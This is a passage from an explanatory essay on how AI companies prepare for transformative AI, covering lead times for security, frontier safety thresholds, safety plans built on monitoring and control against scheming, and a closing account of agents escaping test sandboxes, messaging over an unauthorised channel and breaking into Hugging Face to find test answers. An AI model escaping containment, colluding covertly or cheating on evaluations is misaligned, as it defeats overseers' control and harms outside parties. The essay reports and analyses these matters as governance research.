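If the company waits a year, it loses the programme's protection in the 10% case and saves at most the cost of running the finished programme for an extra year. If that cost is $200 million, starting now is worthwhile as long as the programme would prevent more than $2 billion of damage, because a tenth of $2 billion is $200 million. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

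If the company waits for better evidence, it may start too late. Suppose it learns in month 12 that transformative AI will arrive in month 30. A programme started at that point would finish in month 36, six months too late. Waiting helps only if the evidence turns out to be reassuring. Big security projects also tend to run late. If this one took 36 months, even a company that started today would be unprotected in 30% of cases.

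Even if the company starts now, it can't finish the programme before transformative AI arrives in the 20% case, but it can do the quickest work first. Suppose that closing known holes and cutting the number of people with access gives half the programme's protection by month six. If arrival is equally likely in every month before month 24, 15 of the 20 percentage points fall after month six, and the company would have at least half the protection in those cases. If it waited a year to begin, the quick measures wouldn't be in place until month 18, and only 5 points would fall after that.

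The company can also delay its own models. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would move 10 of the 20 points past month 24, when the programme is complete. A six-week delay would move only a little over one point. Both figures assume that no competitor gets there first. If one does, the delay gains nothing, which is one reason some people think a careful developer must stay at the frontier.

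Anthropic has recently used both methods. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic did this to better protect the weights and improve alignment, which means getting AI to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

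### Owing more than a bystander

Builders who dig a hole in the pavement have to fence it off. A passer-by who notices the hole doesn't, though it would be kind of him to warn people. The builders owe more because they made the hole, they profit from the work, and the people who might fall in never agreed to the risk. The same reasons apply to AI companies if their models could help someone attack a hospital's computers, or could carry out such an attack themselves.

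In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under this test, people are at fault if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The lead-time calculation is very similar, but Hand's test includes other people's losses. If thieves used a stolen model to shut down a power grid, most of the damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. A company might reasonably wait a year to prepare if it counted only its own losses, but have to start today if it counted everyone's.

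Believing in short timelines makes the harm foreseeable. A company that had warned the public that its models might become dangerous by 2028 could not plead ignorance, as a company that had never considered the possibility could. OpenAI accepted an obligation of this kind in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called for an "extremely high standard of acting responsibly" from individual companies.

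Amodei has also accepted the main factual premise, that preparation can reduce the danger. In his November essay, he says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a developer that leaves out a safeguard has chosen a bigger risk for everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks small. If he is right, preparing is not enough, and developers should perhaps not build transformative AI at all.

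A developer might reply that someone else would build the same AI anyway. This could be a decent reason to build it, but not to build it carelessly, because other companies' models would not make its own weights any easier to steal. The developer may also have helped to cause the competition it cites, since Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race.

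### What investors and recruits are told

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before selling shares, describes powerful AI much as Amodei's 2024 essay does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company has more than $500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments for computing power alone at about $800 billion. He reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

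Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained to CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

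This is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it looks. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. An investor can also make an honest bet on an unlikely outcome. If the payoff is large enough, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2028 might justify the spending.

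But then the company should use the same 20% when it plans its safeguards. Outsiders could check this by asking the company which arrival dates it used in its spending plan and its security plan. If it is buying chips for 2028 but doesn't expect to secure its model weights until 2030, it needs a good explanation for the gap.

Spending on safety is a less reliable sign of whether a company is preparing. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Protecting model weights depends far more on staff and secure buildings than on computing power, so a share that sounds low for a company warning of existential risks may not mean it is neglecting that work. The sample week may also not have been typical.

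Employees have a claim too. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Some of them presumably turned down other offers. If the company dropped the practice after they joined, it would have recruited them on false terms.

A company can avoid the argument from candour by keeping quiet about its forecasts. It would still have to answer the other two arguments, because keeping quiet would not shorten a 24-month programme or make its models safer.

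### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about short timelines in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

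Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and some forecasts now put AGI close enough to meet the trigger. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If the chance were the same in the second year, the chance over two years would be 1 − (2/3)² = 56%. AGI on OpenAI's definition should be easier to build than the superintelligence he has in mind, so its probability should be higher. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is right, the trigger is far from being met.

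Even on Christiano's forecast, it isn't clear that the clause applies, because his estimate covers all developers combined, while OpenAI promised to assist a single project. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but no single company's chance exceeds 50%. OpenAI could therefore keep competing, consistent with the wording of its typical trigger, even if AGI was more likely than not to arrive within two years.

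The other project must also come close to AGI "before we do", which most naturally means that OpenAI has to help only if it has fallen behind. That makes the promise least useful when two companies are almost level, which is when a race leaves the least time for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have been alternating in the lead, and each had one of the top two models in November. If Brockman was right in September that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's own model, Anthropic could no longer get there first.

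It is also unclear whether Anthropic is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", because the Charter contains no test for either term. Supporters could cite the delayed training run and the data Anthropic gave METR, while critics could cite its models getting into other companies' systems.

It doesn't specify who would decide either, so the decision would presumably fall to OpenAI's own boards. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns about a quarter of its shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, the Foundation's board has 11 directors, and all except Christiano and Zico Kolter also sit on the company's board. So nearly everyone who would vote on whether OpenAI should stop competing also has duties to the investors who would lose money if it did.

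OpenAI has not invoked the clause, and its recent statements suggest it has moved away from the thinking behind it. The promise survived the company's restructuring in October 2025, according to a comparison by the campaign Not For Private Gain. But Index.vn notes that the five new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out stepping aside. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* reports that, under the principles, OpenAI does expect to sometimes need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI's June policy agenda (2026) described the five principles as guiding its work.

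Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They do not mention the clause. If they are right, there is a real case against two leading companies joining forces, because the combined project might have no serious rival. But OpenAI has not withdrawn its older promise, and it has a financial interest in finding that the conditions don't hold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the wording, the change of view or the money matters most.

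The lead-time argument applies to the promise itself. Before OpenAI could assist Anthropic, the two companies would have to agree on who would supply chips and staff, who would control the resulting model and what would happen to OpenAI's investors. Lawyers could easily spend most of a year on those terms, and competition regulators might object. If OpenAI meant to keep its promise within two years of AGI, it would want a draft agreement before the promise was triggered.

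### Acting on uncertain forecasts

Serious forecasters disagree by decades, but a company doesn't need to settle the disagreement to know whether a precaution is worthwhile. If an extra year of security costs $200 million and would prevent $20 billion of damage, it is worth paying for at any probability above 1%. In the earlier example, someone who put the chance of arrival between months 24 and 36 at 10% and someone who put it at 2% would both start now. They would disagree about a precaution that cost $1 billion, because the threshold would then be 5%.

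A company that has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also struggle to argue that a forecast can't oblige it to act. Those contracts already commit it to acting on a guess about how much AI its customers will want in a few years. A guess good enough to justify building a data centre should also justify securing it.

The argument becomes dangerous when people apply it to tiny probabilities of enormous losses. If the loss is human extinction, even a one-in-a-billion chance can seem to justify almost any precaution. A sensible company would therefore use probabilities from forecasters with a decent record and want some evidence that the precaution works. It would also want better evidence before stopping work for a year than before changing who can copy its weights, since a mistaken stop costs far more.

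### The cost of a false alarm

In the security example, the programme finishes earlier than necessary in 70% of cases. The company has then paid extra running costs and bought equipment that may be out of date by the time it is needed. Engineers who could have been fixing today's products have been working on a threat that hasn't arrived. If executives declare an emergency in 2027 and nothing happens, fewer people may listen to them in 2032.

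These drawbacks are real, but they are much larger for some precautions than for others. Amodei calls six weeks of delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. That is weak evidence about the delay, because the essay announcing it also described how Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as this part of the essay drew attention.

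A company can limit the damage from a false alarm by spending in stages. For example, it might pay for the design of a secure data centre now and decide in six months whether to build it. This keeps the option open for a small part of the full price. A company can also protect its credibility by publishing a probability with its warning. If it says something has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and it doesn't happen, nobody has good reason to accuse the company of crying wolf.

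### Whether preparation feeds the race

If a company announces that superintelligence may be a year away, its competitors may hire faster and cut their safety tests, and governments may decide they must not let a rival country build it first. This is a good reason for executives to be careful about what they say, but a much weaker reason not to prepare, because most preparation needs no announcement. A company can restrict access to its model weights without telling anyone when it expects AGI. Good security may even slow the race, since a competitor that can't steal a model has to spend the time and money to build one.

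Some preparation does require discussing when transformative AI might arrive, because officials can't plan for something nobody has told them about. A company could privately give them its internal forecasts and the evidence behind them, and keep dramatic claims about timelines out of its advertising.

Preparation can also make racing feel safer than it is. If managers treat a new security system as permission to train a stronger model sooner, the company may end up taking as much risk as before. So it should decide how much protection each level of capability requires before its safeguards are finished.

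### Whether the duty belongs to governments

Governments can do things that no company can, such as making rules for every developer and negotiating with other countries. Asianet Newsable reports that Amodei himself thinks voluntary action is not enough and wants the rules to become mandatory. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

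But laws may not come in time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take over Congress in January. Even then, the White House might not welcome a bill. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If Congress passed a law in the summer of 2027, regulators would still have to write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them, and on the shortest forecasts transformative AI would arrive before they finished.

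A company also has information and access that governments lack. Officials can require Anthropic to protect its weights, but Anthropic's own staff have to do it. According to Mynavi News, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of due care, even if they have followed every AI rule.

The objection is right about problems that need collective action. One company can't stop its competitors from cutting corners, and it would be unreasonable to blame it for that. But it can still give officials accurate information and refrain from lobbying against reasonable rules. In 2023, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily start implementing parts of what a future international agency might require. A company that did so would already have much of the paperwork and testing in place when those requirements became law.

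### What is worth doing on any timeline

Many preparations would be useful even if transformative AI were twenty years away, because current AI systems are already valuable to thieves and sometimes do things their developers did not want.

| Preparation | Use if transformative AI is twenty years away | Cost of starting too early |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and internal systems | Spies, criminals and dishonest employees can steal today's models | Some running costs and equipment that goes out of date |
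| Limiting and watching what AI agents do | Agents have already broken into outside companies' systems | Slower work for the staff who use them |
| Deciding who can stop a training run | Someone needs this authority in any serious incident | A little management time |
| Drafting agreements with governments and competitors | They will need to share warnings about attacks and faults | Legal fees, and probably some redrafting |
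| Delaying a training run | Little, unless staff use the time for other safeguards | Lost revenue and a smaller lead |

A developer that expects AGI in 2045 has good reason to do almost everything in the first four rows, so uncertainty about the date is a poor excuse for not having started on them. That developer could take longer over the expensive parts and would have little reason to delay a training run just to gain time. A developer that expects AGI in 2028 should do the same things faster and be much more willing to delay training runs, because otherwise some of its safeguards won't be finished.

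## The warning thresholds companies have set for themselves

A company that can't tell whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 can tie its safeguards to what its models can do instead of to a date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for doing this, called a frontier safety framework. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must adopt particular safeguards or make particular decisions.

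A warning threshold needs a sign, a way to measure it and a planned response. For example, a town might agree to evacuate when the river reaches four metres on the gauge at the bridge. Residents who disagree about whether it will flood this year can all accept that rule, and they will find it easier to accept before a flood than during one. If they had agreed only to leave "when the river gets dangerous", they would still be arguing about whether to leave as the water rose. No one has an equally good measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and most of the problems with AI companies' thresholds follow from that.

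### What the companies have promised

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

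- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the old rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling comes largely from automating research or engineering, and not from extra staff or chips, so that more of the same trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

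Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic notes that doubling what its researchers get done would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, one for accelerating research and one for automating it. Google ties them to a security scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most dishonest employees, and level 4 should stop most operations by the best state hackers.

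| Company and level | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace the research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Pursue stated goals on security, logging, alignment and misuse, and report on them with outside review |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet OpenAI's High standard of security |
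| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security at about RAND level 3, and a reviewed safety case |
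| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost | Security at about RAND level 4, and a reviewed safety case |

Google describes its first warning sign with the word "substantially" and gives no number. The company's October safety report found no significant acceleration. Two weeks after Brin's remark about the treadmill, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that AI was already improving the speed at which Google trains and releases models, according to *2027*, a post on therandomarchivist's personal blog. Both statements could be true, because nobody outside Google can say how large a speedup counts as substantial.

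Anthropic has the most precise warning sign of the three but one of the softest responses. At the threshold, it plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, log all its critical AI development, have AI search the logs for problems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programs combined. A second, more demanding list covers what the whole industry should do, including protecting against top state hackers and a developer's own chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list unilaterally.

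GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments. In May 2025, under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that approach and a pledge to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

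### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

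METR still accepted the conclusion. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed, but it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly for reasons it had not given. METR advised Anthropic to look for leading indicators of faster progress. Its complaint about acceleration short of full automation turned out to matter most, because Anthropic later reached the threshold through that kind of acceleration.

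Anthropic published its next risk report, 186 pages covering February to July, on 14 August. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident this time. It still rated the risk from automated research low, but models now scored so high on its best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer showed how far a model was from danger. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. It was fairly confident that other causes had started the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping it going.

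On 5 November, in a review of the August report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" by then. Both findings can be true because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator, which shows how close the question was. On Anthropic's ninefold example, a speed-up of 1.97 means a gain of 76 times in a year, while a speed-up of 2 means 81 times.

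Anthropic announced in its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

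A day before that last version, Anthropic had released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. It added that the model seemed nowhere near able to replace the research staff. This judgment is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace, so they don't strictly conflict, but the difference may affect what Anthropic owes. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed it and none of its models has, a lawyer could argue that this requirement doesn't apply yet. Anthropic would be unwise to rely on that argument, because its list of plans for the threshold also includes outside review.

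Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's plan for the threshold is to finish a list of projects, the security moonshots, which it had already launched by April. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* described the threshold as having activated Anthropic's security protocols, which makes the response sound automatic. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

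McCandlish said on 5 November that a report due within weeks would cover where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy and what new steps it was taking on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering changing the policy to keep people in control. Later in November Anthropic postponed its next big training run, although its list of plans for the threshold didn't require it to. Its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

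### OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. According to therandomarchivist's account of the system card, OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it released to outsiders. Sol did not reach that rating. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened its internal security.

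In one test, the models had to rewrite the training process for a small language model, using short experiments on a single type of chip. Astra cut the training time by 43% on average (about a 1.75-fold speedup) and Sol by 15% (about 1.17-fold). The difference is real, but it covers only one skill that AI research needs. The test doesn't settle whether having Astra is like having a good mid-career engineer for every researcher, because such an engineer also works out what is worth training and why a run has failed.

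One could argue that OpenAI was late by the standard of the 2025 framework. Most of its researchers were running several agents at once by mid-October, so the company seems to have given everyone an assistant before it released Astra. But those agents still failed at about two thirds of the longer tasks when working unaided, and an engineer with that record would not count as highly capable. The threshold is vague enough that OpenAI could have defended a date several months earlier or later.

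OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cybersecurity but released them with safeguards, so a Critical rating alone evidently doesn't prevent release. The Critical level for self-improvement would be a harder test of the framework, because that danger begins inside the company, while the model is still helping to build the next one.

### Is "about twice" twice?

METR's best guess was that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In Anthropic's example, where the gain at the original pace is ninefold a year, a factor of 1.3 would make the yearly gain 17-fold and a factor of 3 would make it 729-fold. Anthropic's policy has no rule for how sure the company must be.

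The benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a proportional scale, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is about 40%. Under METR's broader judgment, that chance is about even. The result of applying a "more likely than not" rule therefore depends on which of METR's two figures one uses.

Other rules would give a clear answer. Assuming that the margin of error keeps the same proportions, Anthropic would count as having doubled its pace at these estimates:

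| Who bears the doubt | Rule | Best estimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Met unless the evidence rules out a doubling | About 1.4 |
| Neither | Met if a doubling is more likely than not | 2 |
| The public | Met only if the evidence rules out anything less than a doubling | About 2.5 |

Nearly all the figures under debate lie between 1.4 and 2.5. Toby Ord thinks the benchmark scores support only about 1.4, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and a jump in size usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. 80,000 Hours, which reports the exchange, adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data on Anthropic and its rivals expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him of it. Even if Ord is right, a company that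 had to rule out a doubling might barely be able to.

When it is unclear whether a company has crossed this threshold, the company should act as though it has. It has the data and decides how much of it others may see. It also earns money from going faster, while much of the harm would fall on other people. And the response at this threshold is a small burden compared with the danger. At a 40% chance of a true doubling, acting is worthwhile if a missed crossing would do more than one and a half times as much damage as a false alarm. Logging its AI development and securing its weights a year earlier than necessary would waste some of Anthropic's money and staff time, but if its models were getting out of hand and it had no logs, it might never find out what they had done.

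This rule puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that gives METR access for eleven weeks may fail the test, while a competitor that measures nothing can say there is no evidence against it. A company that has made no serious measurement should therefore also be treated as having crossed the threshold. The rule makes less sense where the response is to stop all development, since a mistaken stop could cost billions and let a less careful competitor take the lead. A company could reasonably require better evidence before stopping development than before keeping logs.

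The baseline is a bigger problem. Anthropic has to compare its pace with progress without significant help from AI, but its staff were already using Claude during the years METR used for comparison. If AI had made research just 5% faster in those years, an estimate of 1.9 would rise to about 2 against a baseline free of AI. But Anthropic's pace must also exceed that of its fastest extended run of progress. If 2024 and early 2025 were unusually slow, as METR suspects they may have been, the fair comparison is with a faster period, and the multiple is smaller.

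The condition about causes is easier to meet. Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's very uncertain guess was 80%. The last clause is stricter because further acceleration has to seem likely, and METR said only that it couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months.

Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties by relying on the words "or expect". Mowshowitz points out that estimates of its speed-up rose within about six weeks from at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 and then 1.9. Part of that rise may come from better data on the same models, but a company that could already see its next few models might well expect them to take the figure past 2. If such an expectation is enough under the policy, Anthropic was right to declare the threshold met in November, and Cotra had good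 grounds for saying so four days earlier. It is less clear whether the threshold had been met in July, and the researchers who knew most about it leaned towards thinking it had not.

A company's expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than its measurements. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing some of the evidence, including forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It used its private forecasts to declare a threshold met, but another company could as easily use its own to explain why a doubling it had already measured would not last.

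### Finding out too late

Anthropic said in the prospectus that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". The company gets a model's benchmark scores after training it, and the research behind the model is older still. Establishing a trend then takes several models. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so, and at a doubled pace it would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress in that time.

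OpenAI's Critical level has the same weakness, but worse. One of its two signs is progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before this sign was confirmed. The other sign, a superhuman AI research scientist, should give an earlier warning, provided someone recognises it.

Security against state hackers takes years to build, which is a reason to set the threshold lower. If the threshold is set at the point where a company needs that security, the company will start building it too late. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. Its published figure would have crossed a threshold of 1.5, for instance, by late September.

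Measures of how people work inside a company could give earlier warning than scores. Anthropic grades its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that no area it measured had reached AL5 by August. Anthropic could promise to finish its logging system before the share of work at AL4, where Claude leads under supervision, passes one half. At the rate that share grew in 2026, finishing the system would already be urgent. But Claude helps make these ratings, so someone else should check a sample before anything important depends on them.

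### Moving the line

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In April, it reworded the threshold for automated research after readers found the definition of doubling unclear. Anthropic said this did not significantly alter the substance. The clarification was useful, because a company that confused twice the productivity with twice the pace would declare the threshold met far too early. Still, Anthropic was revising its own threshold seven months before declaring that it had been met.

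There is a good case for letting companies make such changes. The tests of research tasks that Anthropic relied on had saturated by August, so a rule that permanently tied its duties to those scores would have been no use for judging the models it was building. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will work. It therefore recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety, without specifying how. It also argues that if one developer followed strict rules while others ignored them, the least careful companies would set the pace.

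Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, everything depends on trusting the company. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can complain but have no guarantee of seeing it in time to object. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, one with no binding provisions on models used inside the company, which are the models that a threshold for automated research concerns.

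A company could keep most of the benefits of flexibility if it could tighten a threshold at once but had to wait, say, three months after publishing a looser one before using it. If a test turned out to be badly designed, the company would have to follow a mistaken rule for those three months. But the wait would prevent it from loosening a threshold in the same week that a new model was about to cross it.

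## Technical preparation: alignment, security and monitoring

A capability threshold protects people only if the required safeguards are ready when a model crosses it. Two well-known lists set out what a developer would need if time were short. One is by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The other is by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic.

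### Two lists for a developer in a hurry

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagined an AI company that fully believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice if this delayed it by no more than three months. He assumed that safety research would produce no great breakthroughs, governments would sign no major treaties and nobody would stop racing.

Under those conditions, he thought two things had to go right to avoid catastrophe. First, the company had to protect its model weights against most state hackers by the time its AI could replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or the model could copy itself outside the company, and the company's other safety work would have little effect on the copy. Second, the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research had to be free of successful scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while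 appearing to cooperate), because the company would be relying on that AI to make its successors safe.

Hobbhahn sorted the work into two layers. The first contains what he considered indispensable:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and truthful
- monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions
- "control", or methods that limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to do harm
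- a much better understanding of scheming, and better tests for it
- strong physical and computer security

The second layer contains better alignment training, basic research such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), published safety plans and a safety culture of a kind he thought only militaries might have. He chose this order because he had only two or three years to work with. Basic research might not produce results in time, while monitoring mostly needed companies to assign engineers to methods they already had. He compared the result to a car with brakes but no seatbelts or airbags.

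The plan's weakest point is that it leaves alignment training to the second layer. If a monitor catches a model scheming, the company still has to fix the model. It may be tempted to keep using the model instead if a competitor is close behind. Control also works only as long as the model can't defeat it.

Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) covers a longer period in three stages. In the first, the developer keeps up with the frontier, aligns its first transformative models well enough to use them, and adds safeguards that would hold even if the models tried to cause harm. In the second, those models do much of the research on aligning stronger ones. The third deals with life after transformative AI has arrived. Keeping up comes first because a developer with weak models can't use strong ones or study their faults, but the same reasoning gives every safety-minded developer a permanent reason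 to race.

AI's practical abilities have grown a little more slowly than Hobbhahn expected. He thought AI would do eight-hour machine-learning tasks fairly reliably in 2026, but in October OpenAI's unaided agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The companies have done some of what he asked. He complained that nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools, though it extended its monitoring that far only after its models had attacked another company.

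### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of the sandboxes, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

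The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had several chances to prevent it or notice it:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not grasp what the message board meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
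| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared internal service | OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

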